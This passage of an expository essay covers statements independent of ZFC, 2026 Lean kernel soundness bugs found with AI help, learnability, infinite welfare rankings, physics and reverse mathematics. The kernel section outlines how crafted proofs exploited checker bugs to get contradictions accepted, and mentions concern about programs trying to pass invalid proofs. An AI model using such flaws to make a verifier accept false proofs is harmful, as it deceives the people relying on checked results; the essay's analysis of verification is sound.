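A proof in Lean or Rocq is therefore no guarantee that ZFC can prove the same statement.

### The bugs that people and AI systems have found

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. But these bugs rarely seemed urgent. Harrison's 2006 conference slides describe a "robust view" that bugs in provers happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results.

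That became harder to maintain on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI's help. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the error to data types defined in terms of other data types. If such a definition had a parameter that the type's contents never used, the kernel discarded the parameter without checking it, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug let this particular expression through. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

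Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers closed five ways to prove a contradiction, including this one. Patrick Hulin found another with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three, which were found with the company's internal models.

One of those three bugs came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal is reliable when it finds an equality but sometimes misses one. The kernel grouped expressions it had already matched, so if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal even if a direct test would have failed. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had come before, and a carefully built proof could exploit this to derive a contradiction. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that used this bug, according to Lean's August notes, but accepted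 one that used another bug, in how the kernel recognised propositions. The remaining bug was a counter that overflowed and corrupted memory, and it affected only checkers that run on Lean's own software.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting an absurdly short proof of that theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, not a flaw in the kernel's logic.

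None of this means that existing theorems are false. Triggering the bugs that OpenAI reported requires deliberately constructed input, which Lean's September notes distinguish from ordinary source code. The bugs matter when a proof comes from a person or program that might be trying to get an invalid proof accepted. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

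AI-written proofs are too long for any person to read, which makes the checker more important. De Moura reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and that a repository for another theorem has more than 50 million. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche that protects against bugs in Lean's compiler. But de Moura warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels does not scale to projects this large.

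### Faulty programs and inconsistent axioms

Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC, or in ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals that Lean needs. Within about a month, people and AI systems found five ways to prove a contradiction in Lean, and all five relied on programming errors. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would also have let them prove a contradiction, but they were mostly examining code, so their failure to find a flaw in the logic is only modest evidence that it is sound.

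Logicians have sometimes proposed inconsistent foundations. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, an ancestor of the logics of Rocq and Lean, had a type of all types, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. The universes of Rocq and Lean avoid that mistake, and the models in set theory give a further reason to trust them. An inconsistency in the axioms therefore seems much less likely than another programming error. It would also be harder to guard against, because every correct checker for the logic would accept the same contradiction, whereas a second checker with a different design can expose a programming error.

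For many safety claims, the checker's logic only has to be consistent. For example, the claim that a program never takes a forbidden action is a universal statement if the program is deterministic and runs without outside input. Robinson arithmetic (Q) refutes every false universal statement, so a consistent theory that includes Q never proves one. The extra assumption in a verification like con-leche's is that the underlying set theory is consistent, which most Lean users already believe.

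Other errors remain possible even with a perfect checker. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) points out that a proof of safety is about a model of how the program runs, which may not match the real machine. The proof may also establish something other than what its readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as theHigherGeometer quotes it, says that for about 38 of 290 results the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

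The engineers who verified these checkers met a statement that their logic could not prove. They got around it by adding one assumption or, in Harrison's other proof, by verifying a system with one axiom fewer. They also have to keep the verification up to date. Lean's developers are redesigning the official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof each time. The logic does not have to get weaker with each version, because the developers use the same assumption about set theory every time and no version of the kernel has to prove it. Agents that had to prove their successors' theories sound did need a weaker logic for each successor.

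## Independence that enters through infinite models

Proof checkers encounter independence because they reason about their own logic. Independence can also arise in practical questions because researchers often describe finite tasks with infinite models, such as ones with infinitely many possible data points, generations or atoms. ZFC may fail to settle a question about the infinite model even when a finite calculation settles each finite version of the question.

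### Learning a set that captures most of the probability

Suppose the owner of a website wants to show the advertisement that appeals to the most visitors. She knows which people each advertisement appeals to, but she doesn't know who will visit and has only a sample of visitors. Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Learnability can be undecidable* to introduce "estimating the maximum", or EMX. In this problem, a learner sees independent draws from an unknown probability distribution and must choose a set from a given collection whose probability is close to the highest in the collection.

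In their main case, the points are the real numbers from 0 to 1, and the learner may name any finite set of them. The distribution puts all its probability on finitely many numbers, so some finite set has probability 1. The learner succeeds if, at least two times in three, it names a set whose probability is at least 2/3. The same number of draws, fixed in advance, must be enough for every distribution. Ben-David and colleagues prove that ZFC does not settle whether such a learner exists.

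The learner has to name numbers that are not in the sample. For example, if the probability is spread evenly over a million numbers, 100 draws cover at most 0.01% of it.

This would be easy if the points were whole numbers, because the learner could name every number up to the largest one it has seen. The chance that the last of n + 1 draws is larger than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1), so after n draws the learner misses at most 1/(n + 1) of the probability on average. After eight draws, this average is at most 1/9, so the learner misses more than 1/3 of the probability at most one time in three.

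### From learning to compression

The method for whole numbers works because the largest number in the sample is enough to specify a finite set that contains the whole sample. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version titled *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, describe the general case as a game. Alice receives a finite set S of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all of S. They may agree on a strategy beforehand. The question is whether Alice can always succeed by sending at most d points, however large S is.

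If she can, a learner exists. It applies Bob's strategy to every group of at most d points in its sample and names all the points in his replies. To see why this works, suppose we make n + 1 draws and hide one at random from the learner. Alice's message about all n + 1 draws contains at most d of them. If the hidden draw isn't in her message, the learner's sample contains the whole message, so the learner names every point in Bob's reply to it, including the hidden draw. The learner therefore misses at most d/(n + 1) of the probability on average, and 9d − 1 draws are enough.

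Conversely, any learner gives Alice a way to leave out a point. Suppose the learner needs d draws, and take a set of more than 1.5d equally likely points. If the learner always named only the sampled points of this set, it would cover less than 2/3 of the probability and fail, so for some sample it must name another point of the set. Alice can leave that point out, because Bob can run the learner on every sample from the points he receives. Repeating this step lets her cut a set of any given size down to a fixed number of points.

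### Why the answer depends on the size of the continuum

The number of points Alice needs depends on the total number of points. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, then ℵ₂ and so on. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁.

A set of size ℵ₁ can be ordered so that each point has only countably many points before it. Alice and Bob agree on such an order and, for each point, on a numbered list of the points before it. Alice sends the last point of S in this order. All the other points of S are on that point's list, so she also sends the one with the highest number. Bob replies with these two points and every point with a lower number on the list. Two points are therefore enough for a set of size ℵ₁. By the same method, three are enough for ℵ₂, four for ℵ₃ and so on.

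No strategy does better. Suppose d points are enough for a set X, and let Y be an infinite subset of smaller size. Each of Bob's replies to a message from Y is finite, so all these replies together contain no more points than Y does and must miss some point x of X. If S consists of x and some points of Y, Alice must send x, which leaves at most d − 1 points to describe the rest. Each step down to a smaller infinite size therefore reduces the number of points needed by at least one. Even the whole numbers require one point, since no single finite reply covers every finite set.

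A learner for the real numbers from 0 to 1 therefore exists exactly when their size is ℵ₁, ℵ₂ or some other ℵₖ with k finite. This condition is weaker than the continuum hypothesis, which is true exactly when Alice needs at most two points. If the continuum hypothesis is true, 17 draws are enough. But forcing also produces universes in which there are more real numbers than any of these sizes, and in those universes no number of draws is enough.

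### Learners that no computer could run

The learner in this result can be any mathematical function. Under the continuum hypothesis, it uses an ordering of the real numbers that comes from the axiom of choice and that no computer could use. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, requires the learner to be Borel measurable, which roughly means that we can build it up from intervals in countably many steps. This is a very mild requirement for anything resembling an algorithm. ZFC then settles the question by proving that no such learner exists.

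The reason is easiest to see if Alice's choice of which point to leave out varies continuously with the points. Suppose that, for one set of m + 1 numbers, she leaves out the largest. We can move these numbers to any other m + 1 positions without letting two of them meet, and she cannot switch to leaving out a different one along the way, so she always leaves out the largest. Infinitely many sets then lead to the same message, and Bob's finite reply cannot cover them all. Hart extends this argument to Borel measurable choices and suggests that the title of the 2019 paper should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

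Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, argues that the result is really about infinite orderings, since the proof uses none of the usual structure of the interval. He considers two restrictions that settle whether a learner exists, with opposite answers. If the learner must be an algorithm, it cannot succeed. If instead the points must be computable numbers, whose digits some program can print, a learner exists. There are only countably many programs, so we can list the computable numbers and use the same method as for whole numbers. This learner is still not an algorithm, because no program can produce such a list.

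Hart notes that rational numbers would label the visitors in the advertising example just as well as real numbers. A program can list the rational numbers, so it can apply the whole-number method to them. The same is true of any data a computer stores, since there are only countably many finite strings of bits. The sets this program names may be far too large to be useful, but whether the program meets the definition does not depend on the continuum hypothesis.

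Ben-David and colleagues trace the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a function rather than an algorithm, and they acknowledge that their example may not arise in practice. The result matters more for the theory of learning. In ordinary classification, the VC dimension determines whether a class of rules can be learned. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Finitely many points and rules are enough to show that the VC dimension is at least a given value. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no quantity with this property characterises learnability in the EMX setting.

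### A learner that can toss coins

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a problem in which random choices avoid the difficulty. The learner sees only examples that belong to an unknown target set and must name, from a given class, a set that is close to the target. In the paper's class, each possible target is either a single point, or a huge set A plus one of the extra points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on.

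If the examples include two different points of A and no extra point, the target must be A with some extra point, but the learner cannot tell which. The true extra point is probably rare, or it would have appeared among the examples. But the learner will often be wrong if it picks a different extra point that turns up often in future cases. If it picks one of 100 extra points at random, that point accounts for at most 1% of future cases on average.

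Without random numbers, the learner has to vary its choice with the examples. It can do this well enough if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. If A is large enough, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado gives an infinite subset of A on which the learner always makes the same kind of choice. If it always names the same extra point, a distribution can make that point a common mistake. If it always names a single point, it misses most of the target. GPT-6-Pro suggested using the Erdős–Rado theorem.

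Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra give A the size ℵ_ω, the smallest size above every ℵₖ with k finite. ZFC does not settle whether the set of real numbers is larger than this. It proves that a learner with random numbers can succeed, but does not settle whether one without them can. On a countable domain, ZFC also proves exactly which conditions a class must meet to have a learner without random numbers.

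### Independence that remains for algorithms

Independence can still arise when learners must be algorithms. Matthias Caro's *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs classes of computable classification rules that encode whether a formal theory is consistent. The class for ZFC has a finite VC dimension, and so is learnable, exactly when ZFC is consistent.

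Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, takes the argument that derives independent statements from the halting problem and applies it to learnability. If no algorithm can tell which classes on a computable list are learnable, then for infinitely many of them ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the class is learnable. This assumes that arithmetic can express the relevant kind of learnability and that ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic.

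These cases differ from the EMX result because they concern what programs do. Sterkenburg notes that most scholars in the foundations of mathematics think such questions have definite answers but disagree much more about the continuum hypothesis. Anyone who trusts ZFC already has a reason to believe that Caro's class for ZFC is learnable.

### Ranking futures that never end

An agent that cares about an unending future has to compare infinite sequences of payoffs. Economists call these utility streams and let each number stand for the well-being of one generation. Two demands on a ranking of streams seem reasonable:

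- **Anonymity:** swapping the well-being of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- **Strong Pareto:** if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better.

We might also want the ranking to be transitive and complete. A ranking is complete if, for any two streams, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking with all these properties exists. His proof starts with the comparisons that the two demands require and leaves the other pairs unranked. The axiom of choice guarantees that some complete ranking extends these comparisons without creating a cycle, but gives no rule for finding one.

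William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that some such non-constructive step is unavoidable. According to *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), Zame proved that any complete ranking that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto yields a set that is not Lebesgue measurable, so the usual definitions of length and probability do not apply to it.

To see why, let x and y be two random streams in which a fair coin gives each generation 0 or 1, and suppose that "x is better than y" has a probability. Reordering finitely many generations does not affect the comparison, so by a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, that probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "y is better than x" has the same probability. They cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams are equally good with probability 1.

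Let x′ be x with the first generation's value switched from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This stream is as random as x, so it is also almost certainly as good as y. Then x and x′ are equally good. But they differ only in the first generation, so one of them is better by strong Pareto. This contradiction shows that "x is better than y" has no probability.

Lauwers showed that a complete ranking satisfying the same two demands yields a different non-constructive object, a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers that is not Ramsey. A collection is Ramsey if some infinite set has either all or none of its infinite subsets in the collection. Every Borel collection is Ramsey, so this one is not Borel. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) extends Lauwers's conclusion to a weaker form of the Pareto demand.

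### Which axioms the ranking needs

ZFC proves that the ranking exists. If ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent, the ranking's existence is independent of ZF with dependent choice, a weaker theory that is enough for most of analysis. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. In 1970, Robert Solovay used the consistency assumption to construct a universe that satisfies the weaker theory and in which every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable, so no such ranking exists there.

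Solovay's work also makes precise the claim that nobody can describe the ranking explicitly. On the same assumption, there is a universe of ZFC in which every definable set of real numbers is measurable, so ZFC cannot prove that any particular formula defines such a ranking. Some universes do have a definable ranking. In Gödel's universe of definable sets, for example, a formula puts all the real numbers in a suitable order, which we can use to define one.

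*Social welfare relations and irregular sets* shows that a complete ranking requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than a non-measurable set or a non-Ramsey collection does.

### What discounting and incomplete rankings give up

The demands do not determine a single ranking, so an agent cannot solve this problem by discovering the correct one. One example is the pair of streams 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …. Each stream is better than the other for infinitely many generations, and no finite reordering changes this. Some complete rankings that meet both demands place the first stream higher, and others place the second higher.

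An agent that maximises expected utility also needs a number for each stream. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, show that numbers cannot represent a complete ranking that satisfies anonymity and even a weaker Pareto demand, one that applies only when the share of the first n generations that gain does not shrink to zero as n grows. Such a ranking still yields a collection that is not Ramsey.

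If designers want an explicit rule, they have to give up one of the other properties. The table compares four ways of ranking streams whose values lie between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Ranks every pair? | Anonymity? | Strong Pareto? | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svensson's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discounted sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparison of running totals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

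A discounted sum multiplies each generation's value by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate. At 1% per generation, the 500th generation counts for less than 1% as much as the first. In return, the agent gets an approximate horizon, because all the generations after the first 2,000 together add less than a five-millionth of the most that the first generation can contribute.

For any program, consider the stream that is 1 at the step where the program halts and 0 everywhere else. Under strong Pareto, this stream is better than the all-zero stream exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can make all such comparisons. An agent that discounts can't always make them exactly either, but it can calculate each discounted sum to any desired accuracy. If it can't tell two sums apart after 2,000 generations, it loses almost nothing by choosing either.

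The long-run average (the lower limit of the averages over the first n generations) treats all generations equally. But it ignores any benefit or harm that reaches only finitely many of them, even a trillion.

It does respect a much weaker Pareto demand in some cases. Under this demand, an improvement has to count only if the share of generations that gain tends to 100%. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) shows that an explicit complete ranking meeting this demand exists exactly when well-being has finitely many possible levels. Finitely many levels are enough because, if neighbouring levels are at least, say, 0.1 apart and almost every generation gains, the average rises by at least 0.1. With infinitely many levels, the gains could shrink towards zero from one generation to the next, and the average might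 not rise at all.

The last rule in the table treats one stream as at least as good as another if, from some generation on, its running total never falls below the other's. It meets both demands but leaves some pairs unranked. In the example above, the first stream's running total is repeatedly one ahead of the second's and then one behind, so the rule doesn't rank them.

The coin-toss argument shows how much an incomplete rule can leave open. If the rule's comparisons are measurable and satisfy anonymity, the probability that it ranks one of two random streams above the other is 0. But an agent's options are rarely as unrelated as two random streams. If an action affects only finitely many generations, comparing running totals amounts to adding up the gains and losses. The rule is least useful when an action affects every later generation.

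### The spectral gap of an infinite material

Physicists often study an infinite lattice of particles because it is simpler than a large finite one. A system's spectral gap is the difference between its two lowest energy levels. Roughly, the system is gapped if this difference stays above some positive value as the lattice grows, and gapless if the energies above the lowest become continuous in the limit. Whether a material is gapped or gapless affects how it behaves at low temperatures.

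Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can use the interactions between neighbouring particles to tell, for every two-dimensional system, whether that system is gapped. They encoded a computer program in the interactions so that whether the system is gapped depends on whether the program ever halts. Tachikawa reports in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) that later work extended the result to one-dimensional chains. If the encoded program searches for a contradiction in ZFC, ZFC cannot settle whether the system is gapped, provided that ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic.

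An engineer might instead ask whether the gap in a finite sample of a given size is at least some value. The sample's energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a computer can calculate them to any accuracy, so ZFC can settle the answer. The calculation may still be infeasible, since the matrix for 300 particles with two states each has about 2 × 10^90 rows. Tachikawa raises this problem in reply to a philosophical paper that dismissed the undecidability result because finite systems are computable.

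The undecidability result also means that small samples can be misleading. A lattice of a given size can encode only a limited number of steps of the computation. If the program halts after more steps than that, halting affects the gap only in larger samples. No general method can predict the size at which this happens, because such a method would solve the halting problem. An agent designing a material can avoid the question by testing it at the size it will use.

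### Quantum fields and measurements

Tachikawa gives a similar example from quantum field theory. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between the particles that make up matter and those that carry forces. A theory with this symmetry breaks it if the theory's lowest-energy state lacks the symmetry. Tachikawa shows that no algorithm can take any given theory from a certain family of two-dimensional theories and decide whether it breaks supersymmetry. He also describes one theory in the family that breaks supersymmetry exactly when ZFC is consistent.

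For any program, mathematicians can write a polynomial equation that has a solution in natural numbers exactly when the program halts. Tachikawa's proof turns such equations into field theories. Here the infinity lies in the range of possible solutions. If the question concerned only solutions up to some fixed size, a computer could check them all.

In quantum measurement, independence can enter through systems with infinitely many dimensions. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (Fritz, 2018) studies finite lists of conditions, each requiring that exactly one outcome in a group occurs. For some lists, ZFC does not settle whether only quantum systems with infinitely many dimensions can meet the conditions. For any fixed finite number of dimensions, the conditions become polynomial equations in real numbers, and an algorithm can determine whether they have a solution.

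These examples from physics are independent because they encode computations, so they don't involve the continuum hypothesis. Someone who accepts that ZFC is consistent can conclude that Tachikawa's theory breaks supersymmetry.

### What the continuum hypothesis cannot affect

No program's behavior depends on the continuum hypothesis or the axiom of choice. This follows from a theorem Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961, which also covers many questions about infinite sequences.

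For programs, a simpler argument is enough. Suppose ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together prove that a program never halts. Using only ZF, we can construct Gödel's universe of definable sets and prove that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are both true there, so the program never halts in that universe. Gödel's universe has the same natural numbers as the full universe, so the program goes through the same steps in both. ZF alone therefore proves that the program never halts. Assuming that the continuum hypothesis is false doesn't let us prove that any more programs never halt either, because forcing, which can make the hypothesis false, also leaves the natural numbers unchanged.

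Shoenfield's theorem goes further. It covers, for example, the claim that for every endless sequence of inputs to a machine, some endless sequence of responses keeps the machine within its limits at every step. This claim is about all infinite sequences, not just those that programs generate. Gödel's universe may lack some of these sequences, but a claim of this form is true in the full universe exactly when it is true in Gödel's. The same holds for claims that some infinite sequence works against every other.

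The theorem does not extend to claims with one more alternation between "for every sequence" and "there is a sequence". One such claim is that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s belongs to Gödel's universe. It is true in Gödel's universe, but forcing can add a sequence that makes it false.

The theorem does not cover the original EMX question, which asks whether a suitable function exists on finite samples of real numbers, because such a function is more complicated than an infinite sequence. Svensson's ranking is also too complicated for the theorem to cover. But if designers used the existence of that ranking to prove that an agent's program never takes a forbidden action, they could also prove this in ZF without the ranking.

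## How strong the axioms behind ordinary theorems are

Logicians have worked out which axioms hundreds of theorems need. Most need far less than ZFC, and many need no more than PA. If ordinary theorems instead needed nearly all of ZFC, we might expect many ordinary questions to need slightly more than ZFC, and so to be independent of it.

### Deriving an axiom from a theorem

Proving a theorem from some axioms shows that they are enough to prove it. To show that an axiom is also necessary, we can assume the theorem and derive the axiom from it. For example, given Euclid's other postulates, the parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem imply each other. Reverse mathematics applies this method to theorems about numbers and about objects that sets of numbers can encode, such as real numbers and continuous functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024)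 traces the field to work by Harvey Friedman in the mid-1970s.

The derivation has to start from a weak base theory, because in a theory that already proves the axiom, the axiom would follow trivially from any statement. The usual choice is RCA₀, which contains basic arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and an axiom that a set exists if a program can compute it from sets already available.

By the monotone convergence theorem, every increasing sequence of real numbers that stays below some bound has a limit. The matching axiom is arithmetical comprehension. Under this axiom, if we can define a property of numbers using "for every number" and "there is a number", but not "for every set", then the set of numbers with that property exists. To derive the axiom from the theorem, we number all programs 1, 2, 3, … and let cₙ be the sum of 2^(−p) over all programs p ≤ n that halt within n steps.

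1. The sums c₁, c₂, c₃, … never decrease and never exceed 1. By the theorem, they have a limit c.
2. To find out whether program p halts, we look for an n at which c − cₙ is less than 2^(−p). If cₙ does not yet include program p, no later sum will, because adding 2^(−p) would take the total past c.
3. We can therefore compute the set of programs that halt from c, so RCA₀ proves that this set exists.

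For instance, program 3 contributes 1/8 if it halts. Once the sum is within 1/8 of its limit, program 3 has either already halted or will run forever.

The same argument works for programs that can check whether a number is in a given set, including the set we have just obtained. Each repetition handles one more layer of "for every number" or "there is a number". A formula has only finitely many layers, so repeating the argument finitely many times gives full arithmetical comprehension.

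In the other direction, arithmetical comprehension proves the theorem. Given a bounded increasing sequence, it provides the set of all fractions that lie below some term, and we can compute the limit from that set. RCA₀ alone does not prove the theorem, because all its axioms remain true if only computable sets exist, and no program computes which programs halt. Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence with no computable limit in 1949, and Friedman turned the idea into an equivalence in 1975.

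### The five standard systems

Adding arithmetical comprehension to RCA₀ gives ACA₀, one of the five systems that logicians use most. RCA₀ proves the theorem listed for it. Each of the other listed theorems is equivalent, over RCA₀, to the main axiom of its system.

| System | Sets that exist | Theorem | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Computable sets | A continuous function that goes from negative to positive is zero somewhere | Below PA |
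| WKL₀ | Also an infinite path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | Same statements of arithmetic as RCA₀ |
| ACA₀ | Also every set defined by a formula about numbers | Monotone convergence theorem | Same statements of arithmetic as PA |
| ATR₀ | Also sets built by repeating such definitions along any countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches an initial part of the other | Above PA |
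| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Also sets defined by a formula that begins "for every set of numbers" | Every closed set of real numbers consists of a countable set and a closed set with no isolated points | Above ATR₀ |

A well-ordering is an ordering with no infinite descending sequence. The ordinals in Goodstein's proof are ordered this way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist in a logical inductor's market.

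All five systems are parts of second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. ZFC is much stronger. It proves that the set of all sets of numbers exists, and hence that second-order arithmetic is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even Π¹₁-CA₀ is much stronger than necessary for most of the theorems that logicians have studied in this way. These theorems come from analysis, algebra, logic, topology and combinatorics. Some are not equivalent to any of the five systems, including Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which some termination provers rely on.

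The results also depend on encoding everything as sets of numbers, which can make a theorem weaker than its usual form. Cousin's lemma is that if we put a small interval around each point between 0 and 1, finitely many of these intervals cover the whole range. WKL₀ is enough to prove such a covering theorem when the intervals form a countable list. Dag Normann and Sam Sanders showed in 2019 that the general version, which allows any rule for choosing the intervals, needs the full set-existence axioms of second-order arithmetic, which are much stronger than WKL₀ but still far weaker than ZFC.

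### Infinite sets that add nothing new about programs

WKL₀ proves that there are sets that no program can compute, but these sets do not help it prove that programs halt. Every Π2 statement that WKL₀ proves, such as "this program halts on every input", is also a theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA deals only with primitive recursive functions, none of which grows as fast as the Ackermann function, and allows induction only for properties that a program can check.

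In the first part of the proof, Leo Harrington showed that WKL₀ proves no statement of arithmetic that RCA₀ does not. He took an arbitrary countable structure that satisfies RCA₀ and added paths through its infinite trees without changing its numbers, much as forcing adds sets. The second part uses results by Charles Parsons and Friedman, which show that RCA₀ proves the same Π2 statements as PRA. In 1985 Wilfried Sieg gave a procedure that converts any WKL₀ proof of a Π2 statement into a PRA proof. Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama showed in 2018 that WKL₀ proves no new Π2 statements even when Ramsey's theorem for pairs with two colours is added.

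Stephen Simpson proposed using these results to justify much of infinite mathematics to someone who trusts only finite reasoning. John Burgess objected that a person who accepts only PRA can check each converted proof, but can't accept in advance that all of them are correct. Accepting this in advance would require the reflection principle for PRA, so this person faces the Löbian obstacle.

### Friedman's conjecture about finite theorems

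Friedman has made a much broader claim about an even weaker theory, exponential function arithmetic (EFA). EFA has the usual rules for addition, multiplication and powers, and allows induction only for properties that we can check by searching up to a stated limit. It can prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, but not that a tower of n twos exists for every n.

Friedman (1999), in *grand conjectures*, proposed that EFA proves every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects. He acknowledged that nobody had carefully established this even for PA, though logicians widely believed the PA version. He thought any logician who took the time to learn one of the proofs could see how to carry it out in PA.

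One reason to expect ordinary theorems to need only weak axioms is that their proofs often cite more general theorems than they use. Friedman gives the example of a paper about finite fields that cites a textbook theorem about all fields. Citing only the finite case removes the strong assumption without otherwise changing the proof. In other cases, avoiding the general theorem requires a different proof. Hilbert's basis theorem, a general result about systems of polynomials, is equivalent over RCA₀ to the claim that no sequence of ordinals below ω^ω descends forever. Earlier mathematicians had obtained nearly all of its concrete applications by longer calculations, which also gave explicit bounds.

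Some very old number theory requires exponentiation. The equation x² = 2y² + 1 has the solutions (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70) and so on, with x growing almost sixfold each time. EFA proves that an equation of this kind has at least n solutions for every n. According to *Is there a "naturally occurring" theorem provable in EFA but not in predicative arithmetic?*, a similar theory without exponentiation does not prove this.

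The philosopher Colin McLarty writes in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2024) that there is no clear counterexample to Friedman's conjecture. But the conjecture covers only theorems published in one journal. The finite version of Ramsey's theorem says that if every group of k objects in a large enough collection is coloured red or blue, some m of the objects have all their groups of k in the same colour. The size needed grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with k, so EFA can't prove the theorem for all k, though PA can. Frank Ramsey published the theorem in another journal in 1930, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that a well-known theorem about finite objects can need more than EFA.

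### What Fermat's Last Theorem needs

Fermat's Last Theorem is an obvious test of Friedman's conjecture because Andrew Wiles published the last part of his proof in the *Annals* in 1995. In *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem*, McLarty (2010) distinguishes the axioms the published proof uses from those the theorem needs.

Wiles's published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses assumptions beyond ZFC. It cites a paper by Barry Mazur, which relies on work by Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné that uses universes. A universe is a set so large that applying the ordinary operations of set theory to its members never leads outside it. An uncountable universe exists if and only if an inaccessible cardinal exists. Number theorists use universes to organise their work and have long known how to avoid them in any particular application, though this makes the proofs more complicated.

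McLarty (2011), in *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic*, later rebuilt even the general tools in finite-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any fixed finite level. This theory is close to the logic of HOL Light and far weaker than ZFC. For instance, one of the standard constructions produces an infinite sequence of algebraic objects, each from the one before. Textbooks gather the sequence into a set using replacement, a ZFC axiom that finite-order arithmetic lacks. McLarty avoids replacement by first finding a single set large enough to contain the whole sequence.

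Nobody has shown that PA can prove Fermat's Last Theorem. PA can't refer to arbitrary real numbers, and it can only approximate some of the infinite symmetries that the existing proof relies on. The logician Angus Macintyre has outlined how to replace these objects with finite approximations. Mathematicians already know some of the necessary bounds, but finding the others would take new work in number theory. McLarty considers it overwhelmingly likely that PA is enough. He considers it wide open whether EFA is, and Macintyre saw little evidence that it would be.

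A different proof might settle the question more easily, but Cheng and McLarty (2026) write in *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that no fundamentally different proof exists. Anthropic's formal proof in Lean does not settle the question either, because Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC.

### The mathematics that science uses

Solomon Feferman argued that science needs no more than PA. He built on a 1918 book by Hermann Weyl. Weyl objected to the principle that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, because defining that bound may require referring to all sets of numbers, including the one being defined. He gave up the general principle but kept the version for sequences, which is enough to prove the monotone convergence theorem and much of the rest of analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ACA₀ as close but not identical to Weyl's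 system.

Feferman designed a more flexible system, named W after Weyl. W can refer directly to functions and spaces, but a theorem shows that it proves no statement of arithmetic that PA does not. Feferman also proposed, as a working hypothesis, that nearly all the mathematics used in science can be carried out in W. He supported this by developing large parts of analysis in W, and he acknowledged a few possible exceptions in speculative physics, such as models of quantum mechanics that use non-measurable sets. Nobody could prove the hypothesis outright, because "the mathematics used in science" has no exact boundary.

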